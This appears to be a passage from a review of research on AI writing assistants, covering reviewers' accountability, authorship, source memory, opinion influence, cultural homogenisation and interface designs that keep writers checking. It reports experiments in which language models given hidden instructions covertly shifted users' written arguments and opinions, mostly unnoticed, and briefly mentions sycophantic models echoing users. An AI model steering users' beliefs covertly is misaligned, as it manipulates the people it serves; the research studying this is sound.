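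In earlier research on accountability, people examined information more carefully when they expected to have to justify a decision. Approving a tool's output feels like signing one's own work, so the manager reads it closely, whereas approving an employee's output feels like supervising, and the employee shares the blame for any error. Managers can train, discipline or dismiss a person who keeps making errors, but those measures do not apply to an AI agent. Wiles and colleagues call this mismatch an "accountability wedge", in which people hold the AI system responsible although only humans can face the consequences.

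That isn't the whole explanation, because people can evidently hold someone else responsible for a document and still read it carefully. Alex's errors are also someone else's, yet the human label didn't weaken checking. Across all firms, managers caught about as many errors in Alex's drafts as in the tool's, although they gave their team 12 points more of the responsibility. In firms with AI on charts, they seem to have caught slightly more errors in Alex's drafts and asked for fewer extra reviews.

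Wiles and colleagues conclude that people treat an AI employee as a new category, neither a tool nor a person. The results fit that description, but it doesn't explain why checking should fall. Managers were only slightly less willing to coach the AI employee than the human one. That is some evidence against a possible explanation, that managers feel they owe a proper review only to a human, who can learn from corrections and may resent careless ones.

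Another possible reason managers checked less is that they trusted ALEX-3 more. Wiles told HCAMag that managers tend to assume their organisation wouldn't give them a bad AI employee, but she also said the problem is less trust than a feeling that "it's already not my job". Her second remark fits the findings better, because the label didn't make managers clearly more confident about signing off the documents.

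It is also uncertain whether assigning more responsibility to the AI led to weaker checking or followed it. Managers divided up the responsibility after they had finished reviewing, so someone who knew she had rushed might have given the AI more of it to excuse herself.

People can also check less even when they are clear about who is to blame for errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* uses a mathematical model to show that a rational worker may delegate more and check less than her employer would like, simply because checking takes effort. Since the documents in the experiment were identical, this could explain the result only if the label changed what managers expected to gain from checking. That might happen in firms that list AI on their organization charts, where managers may have seen agents do good work or know that someone else reviews it. A follow-up experiment could test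 this by telling all participants the same error rate and review procedure.

### People who take the blame themselves

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. In four experiments, a total of 1,801 participants imagined a bank employee who processes loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. In some versions the team had discriminated against applicants, and in a milder one it had made a filing error. Nothing in the story indicated which team member was at fault.

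Participants then rated the employee's responsibility on a 100-point scale. They gave higher ratings when the employee's partner was an AI system than when it was a person, by 7 to 10 points if they imagined themselves as the employee and by 9 to 14 points if they judged someone else in that role. People usually try to avoid blame, so they might have been expected to shift it to the AI system.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People think an AI system works within limits set by others, so they look for the person who could have questioned or overruled it. The ratings supported this explanation. The researchers found no support for two alternatives, that AI threatens people's sense of worth or that people think it has too little of a mind. They did not preregister the four experiments, but the effect appeared in all of them.

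The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Wiles and colleagues mainly compared an AI employee with an AI tool, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. A person could feel most responsible when using a tool, somewhat less when working with an AI teammate, and least when working with a human colleague. The averages across all of Wiles and colleagues' managers fall in that order, with managers giving themselves 59% of the responsibility with the tool, about 58% with the AI employee and about 56% with the human employee. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance, so they are compatible with both findings but add little support to either.

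In firms that list AI agents on their organization charts, however, managers took less responsibility with the AI employee than with the human one, which contradicts Nyilasy and colleagues' result. This may be because companies that give an agent a job title also let it act without asking, and people probably blame an agent more when they see it as more independent. If so, the agent's actual authority matters more than its label. Researchers could test this by varying the label and the authority separately.

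The experiments also differ in what people were responsible for. Nyilasy and colleagues asked about harm that had already happened between equals. Wiles and colleagues asked supervisors about documents they had just approved, before anything had gone wrong. A person might skim an AI employee's report because it feels like the agent's work, then blame herself when an error comes out later. Nyilasy and colleagues did not measure checking, so their results don't show that people who feel responsible for an AI partner's mistakes do more to catch them.

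### Approving a draft and writing one

Wiles and colleagues came close to testing whether people miss more errors when the same output is described as a colleague's work. The description made little difference for most managers. Earlier experiments on wording gave similar results. The "blue team" label in Nass, Fogg and Moon's 1996 experiment had no effect, and humanlike product descriptions did not increase overall trust among Inie's participants. In Cheng and colleagues' research, advice had about the same influence whether people thought a human or an AI system had written it.

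A perception that a writer forms over months of use might still matter more than a label. The subgroup result, if real, suggests this, since the label had an effect only among people whose everyday experience supported it.

The managers' task was also unlike most writing with an assistant. They had not chosen the topic, given instructions or watched the text develop, and they first saw the documents when the timed task began. A writer who has spent an hour on an essay knows what it is supposed to argue, which should help her notice when a paragraph goes wrong. But she may also have read its sentences so often that she no longer notices what they say.

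Wiles told HCAMag that she would read an e-mail drafted by ChatGPT before sending it because "it has my name at the bottom". If people check text because they are responsible for it, calling AI an employee or teammate may matter less to a novelist or a student, whose name is on the work, than to a manager approving a report from another part of the company. Most writers are in roughly the same position as the tool group, who were told that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool.

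The experiment is more informative about agents that deliver a finished draft for approval. A communications officer who receives a press release every morning from an agent with a name and a job title is in nearly the same position as the managers who reviewed ALEX-3's work. But the planted errors, such as an absurd job requirement, are probably easier to spot than the errors a good late-2026 model makes, and the managers were under unusual time pressure, with 20 minutes for five documents.

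The AI employee label accounted for few of the errors that managers missed. In firms with AI on their organization charts, managers missed 63% of the planted errors even when they thought they were checking a tool's output. The label added at most about 7 percentage points, so an employer who only renamed ALEX-3 "the drafting software" would still miss most of its mistakes.

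## Effects on authorship, memory and opinion

A writer who catches every mistake in the assistant's text can still be affected by it. She may feel that the text isn't hers, forget which parts she wrote, or shift her opinion towards the one in the suggestions. Seeing the assistant as a collaborator could contribute to any of these effects, but the text alone may be enough to cause them.

### Signing text that feels like someone else's

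Writers often put their names on text that they don't feel they own. For *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Draxler, Werner and colleagues asked 30 people to post four postcards to a blog, all about an imaginary trip to New York. Participants wrote one postcard themselves, and GPT-3 wrote the other three. They could change up to 30 words of one and choose another from three options, but they had to accept the last as it was.

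On a scale from "me" to "AI", participants placed all three AI postcards much closer to "AI" than the one they had written themselves. Yet no more than 7 of the 30 mentioned the AI in the blank author field of any postcard. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect.

People felt more in control when they could edit the postcard, but it didn't clearly feel more like theirs. They tended to agree that the AI was writing and they were assisting (a median of 5.5 out of 7), and to disagree that they were writing and the AI was assisting (a median of 3). Thirty changed words may be too few to make a text feel like one's own.

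More than half of the participants (17) thought nobody should have to disclose AI help. One called the AI "just a tool" for expressing what the writer means. Someone who sees the assistant as a tool may therefore have less reason to credit it than someone who sees it as a partner.

In a second experiment, 96 other people each posted two ready-made postcards. The researchers said that one was by an AI and the other by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, though GPT-3 had written both. This time participants chose the author from a menu, and 71 credited the AI while 79 credited Sasha. Draxler and colleagues report a highly significant difference, but their test statistic of 31.9 can't be right for these counts, since the highest possible value is 8.

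The share of people crediting the AI rose from at most 23% in the first experiment to 74% in the second. The menu probably explains much of the increase, because it reminded people that they could list an AI. If so, many participants in the first experiment left the AI out because they didn't think of software as something to name in an author field, not because they were hiding its help. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so this explanation needs a direct test.

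The second experiment also shows that perceived role can affect ownership even when the text is the same. Participants felt slightly more ownership of the postcard when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought Sasha had (0.21 standard deviations). If making an assistant more humanlike has a similar effect, writers who see it as a collaborator should feel less ownership. But the experiment compared a machine with a person, a bigger contrast than a tool with a collaborator, and the effect was still small. The much larger loss of ownership in the first experiment came from not having written the text.

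Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, came closer to comparing a tool with a collaborator by building three creative-writing assistants with the same functions. They presented one as an agent, one as a tool and one as magic, a style that commercial products often suggest with wands and sparkles. Eighteen writers each used one version. Those using the agent version were more inclined to think about what the AI had contributed to the ideas. Presentation may therefore shape how people think about ownership, but interviews with only about six writers per version can't establish how much ownership people lose.

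### Which kinds of help cost the most ownership

Writers lose the most ownership when AI helps with the part of the work they consider their own. For *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 109 papers and interviewed 15 writers, using Flower and Hayes's division of writing into planning, translating (turning ideas into text) and reviewing. Writers who care most about content, such as academics, wanted to own the planning, while those who care most about form, such as novelists and poets, wanted control over the translating and reviewing.

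A historian might therefore let an assistant smooth her sentences and still feel that the article is hers, but feel differently if it had suggested the thesis. A poet could mind help with wording more than help with ideas. A novelist may care equally about plot and prose, so writers don't divide strictly into these two groups.

The amount of text the assistant writes also affects how people feel about the work. Reza and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which suggesting whole paragraphs improved the writing but made people less satisfied because they felt less independent. In another, people felt more ownership when they had written more of the text themselves, which agrees with what Park and colleagues found over a session.

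The evidence suggests that an assistant that imitates the writer's style does not solve the problem. Draxler and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the writing of half the people in their first group, and falsely told the other half that they had done the same for them. The two halves felt similar ownership, but with only 15 people in each, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. In *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (Hwang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 19 professional writers tried GPT-4 with and without personalisation. They liked the personalised version, but for them authenticity depended more on the experience of creating the work than on whether it sounded like them.

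Hwang and colleagues also surveyed 30 keen readers, who couldn't tell the AI-assisted passages from the writers' solo work and were fairly relaxed about the use of AI. A text can therefore seem authentic to readers even when it doesn't to its writer. Readers may still get a different impression of the writer, because AI text favours certain words and tones. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes systematic differences in how readers perceive people who write with AI and their opinions.

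### Forgetting who wrote what

A writer can credit the assistant accurately only if she remembers what it contributed. Psychologists distinguish *item memory* (remembering that one has seen something before) from *source memory* (remembering where it came from). A writer may recognise a sentence from her report and still be wrong about whether she or the assistant wrote it.

According to the leading theory, people infer where an idea came from rather than retrieving a stored label. They use remembered details such as where they were, how the words looked, and how much effort the thinking took. When those details are weak, they rely on cues like how familiar the idea feels or how easily it comes to mind. AI text makes the source harder to remember because it fits the writer's topic and appears in the same document and font as her own sentences. Text that reads smoothly can also feel self-written,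 so the better prose of late-2026 models could lead to more mistakes about who wrote what.

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested source memory with 184 people in the United States and Britain. Participants came up with five ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean. They expressed each idea in one to three keywords, then wrote a sentence about it. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1-mini helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so that everyone produced some work entirely alone, some entirely with AI, and some with AI at only one of the two steps.

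About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and then answered the same question about the wording. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory. The table shows the estimated share of correct answers.

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
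|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92% | 92% |
| With AI | Alone | 38% | 79% |
| Alone | With AI | 64% | 80% |
| With AI | With AI | 79% | 89% |

People were right only 38% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. When they had taken an idea from the chatbot and written the sentence themselves, they claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time. When they had thought of the idea and the chatbot had helped with the sentence, they gave the AI some credit for the idea 36% of the time.

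Zindulka and colleagues describe the drop in correct answers from 92% to 38% as a 95% fall in the odds of a correct answer. Odds here are the number of right answers for every wrong one, which fell from about 12 to about 0.6.

Part of the pattern may come from the test, which showed people the sentence but not the original keywords. Someone who remembered who wrote each sentence but had forgotten where the ideas came from could assume that each idea had the same source as its sentence. That assumption would be right whenever the two sources matched and wrong whenever they differed, so the 79% for work done entirely with AI could reflect this shortcut as much as good memory. The researchers also fitted a model that separates remembering from guessing, and estimated that people remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised, compared with 62% of the sentences.

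Participants had little sense of when they were wrong. For AI ideas they had put into their own words, their average confidence was 80 out of 100, only 5 points lower than for work they had done entirely alone. On average, they were slightly more confident when they were wrong about these ideas than when they were right.

Misremembering where an idea came from matters when a journal, court or university asks for a declaration of AI use months after the writing. A student may sincerely but mistakenly say that the main idea of her essay was her own. She could also attribute her own idea to the assistant and lose credit she deserves.

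No study has tested whether seeing the assistant as a collaborator affects source memory. Zindulka and colleagues didn't ask participants how they saw the chatbot or vary its presentation. According to the theory, similar-looking text from any source should cause confusion, whether or not the writer sees that source as a collaborator. Zindulka and colleagues describe an older experiment by Landau and Marsh in which people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying down an experimenter's sentences, and later confused the two. A vivid partner might even improve source memory, because a writer may find it easier to remember that "Evidence Partner" suggested a statistic than that it appeared in grey text at the cursor.

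### Opinions that follow the suggestions

An assistant can influence a writer's beliefs without arguing with her. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two received inline suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good or that it is bad, depending on the group.

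Separate judges then labelled each sentence as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, much less than the writing did.

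Convenience explains some of the change in the writing, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant most. But those who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences also moved towards the assistant's side. Few participants noticed the assistant's slant, and even among those who probably disagreed with it, only 30% said its suggestions weren't balanced.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in 2026. Dolan (2026) describes the first in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In that experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those who had slanted suggestions from GPT-3.5 ended up almost half a point closer to the position they favoured than those who wrote alone. About 30% of the people with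 suggestions accepted none, and their opinions shifted too. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the people who accepted none probably started further from the position the suggestions favoured, which makes their shift more convincing evidence of the suggestions' influence.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions moved towards the slant of GPT-4's suggestions among people who received them, but didn't move among people who wrote alone.

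Warnings did not help, whether given before or after people wrote. Accounts differ on how explicit the warnings were. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* compares them to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. But in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, senior researcher Mor Naaman says people were told the AI would be, or had been, biased. If he is right, the influence doesn't seem to depend much on trusting the assistant to be fair.

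In the first experiment, another group read the same arguments as a plain list before writing. The list changed opinions less than the suggestions did, so something about encountering the arguments while writing adds to their effect. *Reactive Writers* (2026) plausibly suggests that writers stop searching their memories for ideas and start evaluating and developing the AI's. People may also infer their opinions from what they have just written, or adjust them to match it.

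None of these explanations requires writers to see the assistant as a collaborator. Jakesch and colleagues gave their assistant no personality, and participants' comments gave no indication that they felt obliged to agree with it. However, its suggestions appeared letter by letter, which can make software seem more human. No study has given writers the same suggestions and varied only whether they came from a tool or a collaborator. The closest evidence is from Cheng and colleagues, who found that advice influenced participants to a similar degree whether they thought it came from a person or an AI system.

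These experiments used deliberately slanted models and measured opinions soon after participants finished writing. They show that a biased assistant can shift people's views, but not how far ordinary products do so or how long a shift lasts.

### Style that moves towards a Western norm

An assistant can also have a slant that nobody asked for. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and then write an e-mail asking their boss for leave. Some wrote alone, and others had short inline suggestions from GPT-4o. The researchers didn't tell the model to favour any culture, but its most common suggestions included pizza, sushi and Christmas.

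With AI suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. Their choice of topics changed, and some also described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. AI text made up 53% of their essays on average, compared with 42% for the Americans. Both groups finished about a third faster, but the Indian participants gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted.

Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that Indians had to modify suggestions more often than Americans, in 63.5% of tasks compared with 59.4%. The evidence for this is weak because their test treats 100 random resamples of the same essays as if they were new data, which makes a small difference look certain. With 144 Indian and 116 American essays, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance.

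An essay that is half written by GPT-4o will sound more like GPT-4o, so the change in the finished essays doesn't show that the writers' own habits changed. To test whether they did, researchers would have to take the suggestions away and see how people wrote next.

The suggestions were grey text at the cursor, with no name, conversation or personality. They still changed the essays, so an assistant doesn't have to be an obvious collaborator to affect what people write. Agarwal and colleagues didn't vary how the assistant appeared, so it is unknown whether an obvious collaborator would change the essays more.

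### How human co-authors and editors differ

AI assistance isn't objectionable just because it influences the writer. Human co-authors and editors also change what people write and believe, and writers often welcome it. People also claim one another's ideas after brainstorming together, and politicians put their names to speeches they didn't write. In Draxler and colleagues' second experiment, 17 of the 96 participants gave Sasha no credit.

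If a writer forgets that her human co-author suggested the central argument, the co-author will probably remember and may object. An AI assistant won't claim credit on its own, although a saved chat could show what it contributed.

A writer also usually knows something about her editor's tastes and politics and can allow for them, but most people in the autocomplete experiments thought the slanted suggestions were balanced. An AI assistant's influence may also work differently. Jakesch and colleagues note that human co-writers tend to change each other's opinions gradually, whereas their assistant affected the writing from the first sentence. Their experiment didn't include human co-writers, so this compares results from different studies.

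AI assistants differ from human editors most clearly in scale. Editors' differing preferences partly cancel out across everything people publish, while a popular model can push millions of writers in the same direction. Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. The shift would have to last until people vote, which nobody has tested, and writers who use models with opposite slants would partly offset each other. Even so, a slant too small to matter in one essay could matter when the same model helps write a large share of a country's essays, letters and posts.

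## Ways to keep writers checking and thinking

Designers, teachers and employers can try to keep a writer thinking before she opens the assistant, while she works with it, or after it produces text. They can also set rules for its use. Some of these methods reduce how much machine text she keeps, while others help her notice errors or feel more like the author. A method can have one of these effects without the others, so it matters which effect the researchers measured.

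### Telling writers about the assistant's values

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tested whether people keep less of an assistant's text if they think the assistant has values of its own. They had 149 people in India and the United States write two short texts each, such as a description of a favourite food or a request for leave. GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time, shown in grey at the cursor.

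The researchers put 15 questions from an international opinion survey to GPT-4o and made bar charts of its answers to give an overview of the assistant's supposed values. One chart showed how important family, work, religion and so on were in its "life". One group saw the charts and then wrote. A second group answered the survey questions before seeing the charts, and a third saw their own answers next to GPT-4o's. The baseline group answered the questions but saw no charts.

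AI text made up 36.4% of the writing in the baseline group and 23.8% in the group that saw only the charts, a relative fall of 34.6%. The fall averaged 20.1% across all three groups with charts, so it averaged about 13% in the other two, which could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues had expected the comparison with people's own values to work best. It seemed to work less well than the plain charts, but that difference could also be due to chance. They suggest the comparison made the AI seem more like a person and therefore more trustworthy, though they didn't measure this.

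The main result is weaker than it looks. The group that simply saw the charts answered the survey questions after writing, while the baseline group answered them before, so the charts weren't the only difference. The people who answered the questions first and then saw the charts are a fairer comparison with the baseline group, and they did not clearly rely on the AI less. The statistical test also treated each person's two texts as independent. If it had counted people instead of texts, the result might not have met the paper's own significance threshold.

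The overview takes only one screen and doesn't interrupt the writing. It may also make the writing somewhat more original. People who simply saw the charts wrote texts that resembled each other less, and about 60% of their texts contained specific details or stories, compared with 39% in the baseline group.

### Why less reliance isn't always better reliance

Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 80 good and 20 bad, and a writer accepts half of each kind, or 40 good and 10 bad. After a warning, she accepts 20% fewer suggestions. The table shows three ways that could happen.

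| After the warning | Good suggestions kept | Bad suggestions kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She rejects more of everything | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| She rejects only bad ones | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| She rejects only good ones | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Her reliance falls by the same amount each time, but she gets better at telling good suggestions from bad only in the second row. Gao and colleagues couldn't distinguish these cases because their suggestions weren't right or wrong. Most were also neutral on the values in the charts, so people who relied less probably rejected many harmless ones. That may be a gain in a personal essay, where much of the point is to use the writer's own words, but in a factual report she might replace a correct sentence with a mistaken one of her own.

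Accepting fewer suggested words doesn't guarantee less influence either. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' first experiment, even the people who accepted none of the slanted suggestions changed their opinions.

Designers can also intervene when the writer makes her request. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes interfaces that add friction so that people write longer prompts. It builds on work by Joshi and Vogel, who found that people felt more ownership of AI stories when they had written longer prompts for them. A longer prompt makes the writer plan more, which takes some time. But it also gives her more room to state her opinion, which a sycophantic model may just repeat back in better prose.

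### Questions about the assistant's plan

A *cognitive forcing function* is an interface step that makes the user think before accepting AI output. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, such steps reduced overreliance on AI advice in decision-making, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating.

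Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions for AI-generated writing plans. Many assistants now show their planned steps, so users can catch a misunderstanding early. In July and August 2025, the researchers had 214 people in Britain and the United States review a plan and a finished draft, both generated in advance by GPT-4o, for each of five tasks: a library notice, an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a set of meeting minutes and a news summary. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft.

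Participants rated how ready the AI's work was to use, completed their group's forcing function, rated the work again, and wrote feedback for the AI. The "assumptions" group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI must have assumed. The "what if" group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". The researchers counted it as overreliance when a participant's feedback accepted flawed work.

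Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt. The two prompts differed clearly from each other, but neither differed clearly from having no prompt. Readers could easily take the abstract's claim that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance" to mean that it did better than no prompt.

The result is stranger in the paper's adjusted analysis, which accounts for people's thinking styles, their experience with AI, and the fact that each of them did five tasks. Adjusted accuracy, meaning the share of cases in which people correctly spotted an error or correctly found none, was 33% with the assumptions prompt and 52% without a prompt. That would mean the recommended prompt made people much less accurate.

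The likeliest explanation is that the analysis coded right and wrong answers the wrong way round. In the raw results, people were less accurate on the tasks with errors, but in the adjusted analysis they were more accurate on those same tasks. Adjusting for individual differences shouldn't do that when everyone did all five. If the percentages are reversed, the groups also fall in the same order as in the raw results:

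| Prompt | People | Adjusted accuracy as published | Adjusted accuracy if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 59 | 42% | 58% |
| None | 60 | 52% | 48% |
| What if | 50 | 58% | 42% |

On that reading, the assumptions prompt raised accuracy by 19 points over no prompt, which would be a large benefit. But the paper gives two conflicting p-values for this comparison, .002 and .33, so the size of the benefit will stay uncertain until the researchers correct the analysis. The researchers also assigned people to groups in rotation, yet the final group sizes were unequal, so the assumptions group probably lost more people before the end. If the impatient people left, those who remained would look more careful. But the group with both prompts kept nearly everyone, so the prompt probably didn't drive people away.

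The experiment provides little evidence about trust because Ghosh and colleagues asked about trust in generative AI only at the start. Afterwards, they treated a changed readiness rating as a sign that people had reconsidered. More people changed their rating with the assumptions prompt than without one, but the difference was no longer clear after adjustment. The groups also did not clearly differ in how much critical thinking they thought they had done. People rated the two prompts together as the most helpful, although the combination did not clearly reduce overreliance. The prompts did not noticeably increase overall mental workload.

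Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the prompts might work. Seven of them opened the source material only after seeing the AI's text, and the prompts often led people back to it. One person had skimmed a draft without knowing how to start checking it but, when asked about assumptions, noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source. Another complained that the what-if prompt "interrupted my thought process". All the participants were reviewing finished work and had been told to give feedback, so they were already looking for problems. A writer in the middle of a paragraph may click through the same prompt without reading it.

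### Chat or a shared editor

The layout of the software can also affect how much people write themselves. *Beyond chat* (Ocampo, Bown and Grace, 2025) compared a plain chat window with a chat window beside an editor where both the person and the AI could change the text. Twenty-three visitors at a Sydney museum event in June 2023 wrote very short science fiction stories with GPT-3.5, twelve with only the chat and eleven with the editor too.

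People with only the chat tended to supply ideas and let the AI write. One compared it to "giving the recipe of a cake to someone and letting it do it", and said using it felt like cheating. People with the editor more often wrote something themselves and asked the AI to improve it. They were more likely to say the story contained their own words, but with so few people, none of the differences in ratings was statistically significant.

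The second study used GPT-4o and an improved editor, with 25 participants and no comparison group. Twenty described the experience as highly enjoyable. But participants who said the AI had done most of the work also said the shared editor made no difference. Some people will ask the AI for the whole story even when they have an editor to write in.

With the editor, people can lose track of who wrote what. One participant was "not quite sure which parts were mine" by the end, and others asked the software to highlight the AI's changes. Zindulka and colleagues found that people are bad at remembering who wrote what a week later, so an editor that mixes human and AI text without marking which is which is likely to make the problem worse. Chat at least makes writers move the text themselves. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* cites an experiment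 in which people felt more ownership when they inserted suggestions by hand than when the software did it.

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends marking the AI's text and offering small suggestions instead of long ones. But in an experiment that Brookings describes, people judged identical slogans more harshly when they were labelled as AI-made, put less effort into the work, and found it slightly less meaningful. They weren't working with an AI system, so the result may not apply to a writer who sees the AI's text marked in her own draft. Still, the marks could lead her either to check that text more closely or to stop caring about it.

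### Showing writers how much they have borrowed

A display could also show a writer how closely her draft follows the assistant's text. Welzel and Vincent first tested whether they could measure this when people don't copy word for word. Their 47 participants read a short story by O. Henry, then analysed a character's decision and rewrote the ending from another character's point of view. Each person had an AI suggestion for one of the two tasks, either a complete answer for the analysis or an outline for the rewriting.

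Besides similarity of meaning, the researchers measured how closely each response matched the AI suggestion in words, grammatical structure and sentiment. Responses matched more closely on all three when people had seen the suggestion. For example, the share of distinct words in common rose from 9.3% to 10.8%. The complete answer clearly affected all three, while the outline clearly affected only sentiment.

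The complete answer always came with the analysis and the outline with the creative task, so either the format or the task could explain the difference. The difference therefore doesn't establish that assistants should give outlines. An outline also has few words to copy, so a writer could use all five of its points and still score low on every measure except perhaps sentiment.

Welzel and Vincent then built an editor with a sidebar of bars that moved as people wrote, showing how closely their draft matched AI text they had pasted in for reference. Of the four students who tried it, one worked to make the bars go "lower, like down, down", and another was reassured to see less overlap than expected. A third decided, "I could rely more on it from what I'm seeing on the panel."

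A low score can evidently make writers feel free to borrow more. Writers may also aim for a low score, which is easiest to get by swapping words until the overlap disappears. That takes effort, but they don't necessarily have to think about whether the claim is true. The bars are also imprecise, because seeing the AI's text raised the average share of common words by less than half of the usual variation between people. With only four users and no comparison group, it is too early to say whether the display improves anything. It seems most useful for a writer who has to declare her use of AI and can't remember how much she used.

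### Copying text or working on a draft of one's own

Some of the better evidence concerns how people use the assistant, regardless of its interface. In an experiment published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and colleagues gave about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management writing tasks that resembled their jobs. *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) describes the experiment for Penn State University, where Yin works. One group wrote unaided, a "passive" group copied and pasted the AI's response, and a "collaborative" group drafted something first and then refined it with AI. Everyone then did another task without AI.

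Compared with writing unaided, copying lowered people's sense of ownership by nearly 20%. It also lowered their confidence that they could do the work without AI and their sense that it was meaningful, each by nearly 10%. The collaborative group's ratings were close to those of people who wrote alone. After the unaided second task, the people who had copied still felt less capable and found the work less meaningful.

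Copying raised people's enjoyment and their satisfaction with the result by up to 29% at the time. When they later had to write for themselves, their satisfaction fell to 21% below that of people who had written both texts alone. Someone who chose how to work by how the last task felt would therefore choose to copy.

The whole experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, so the effects described as lasting were observed only over minutes. Tkacik's account suggests that returning to manual work can't easily undo the damage, but one further task isn't enough to show that. According to the abstract, quoted in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, a follow-up survey of 270 people found similar patterns in other kinds of work, but a survey can't show whether passive AI use or feelings of meaninglessness came first.

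In this experiment, "collaborative" describes a procedure in which people wrote a draft themselves. Doing that may be enough to make them feel like the author, whether or not they think of the AI as a partner. Qin and colleagues got a similar result by having people list their own ideas before seeing the AI's. The drafting experiment measured feelings, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that people who draft first catch more of the assistant's mistakes, though they do have something to compare its version with.

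Weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. Students quoted in *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* (2026) kept a sense of ownership when they set the goals, judged the output, revised it in their own voice and could explain the final work. Asianet Newsable reports a study in which people who questioned, changed or rejected AI suggestions had more confidence in their own thinking. That study is correlational, so it may be that confident people are quicker to reject suggestions.

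Employers also hear the opposite advice, that the AI should go first. Fortune reports that the researchers who found that AI help made the next unaided task more boring suggest letting AI outline a performance review and having the manager tailor it. The manager still writes, but the AI does the planning, which includes deciding what the employee did well and badly. That is probably the part the manager most needs to do herself.

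### Less humanlike assistants, and ones that ask questions

Designers could easily remove a writing assistant's social cues, such as its name, first-person language and moving cursor. This may make the assistant less distracting, but there is little reason to expect writers to check it much more carefully. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that humanlike cues did not raise trust overall. That evidence is indirect, and no experiment has removed these cues from a writing assistant and counted the errors that writers then miss.

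Making the assistant agree less may be a better change, because agreement raises trust. Writers can supply some of the disagreement themselves by treating the assistant partly as a rival. Personalisation may also be a bigger concern than a friendly name. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), people whose assistant drew on passages they had highlighted relied on it more, edited less and wrote shorter drafts. They rated their sense of ownership at 3.72 on average, compared with 4.80 for people without this feature. The text may have seemed to need less work because it already reflected their interests.

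An assistant could also ask the writer questions or comment on her draft and leave the writing to her. Researchers have tested versions of this, but mostly for how people feel about it:

- *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) compared an assistant that supported people's own writing about gratitude with one that wrote alongside them. People with the supporting version credited themselves with more of the text on a slider, but a separate ownership scale showed no difference, and neither did confidence in their writing. They also found it less pleasant and harder to use.
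- In *Who Owns the Text?*, which had 176 participants, coaching from an assistant with a persona lowered ownership by about 0.85 points on a seven-point scale compared with writing unaided. Ordinary suggestions lowered it by about 1.0, so coaching preserved very little.
- *AnchoredAI* (2025) reports that attaching AI comments to the passages they concern improved writers' sense of agency and ownership.

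None of this establishes that an assistant that asks questions helps people catch more errors. It may prevent some errors because it doesn't write any of the text, so it can't introduce a false date, for example. But the writer loses most of the time that an assistant would otherwise save, and if she is in a hurry, she can switch to another program that will write the paragraph for her.

### One person responsible for each output

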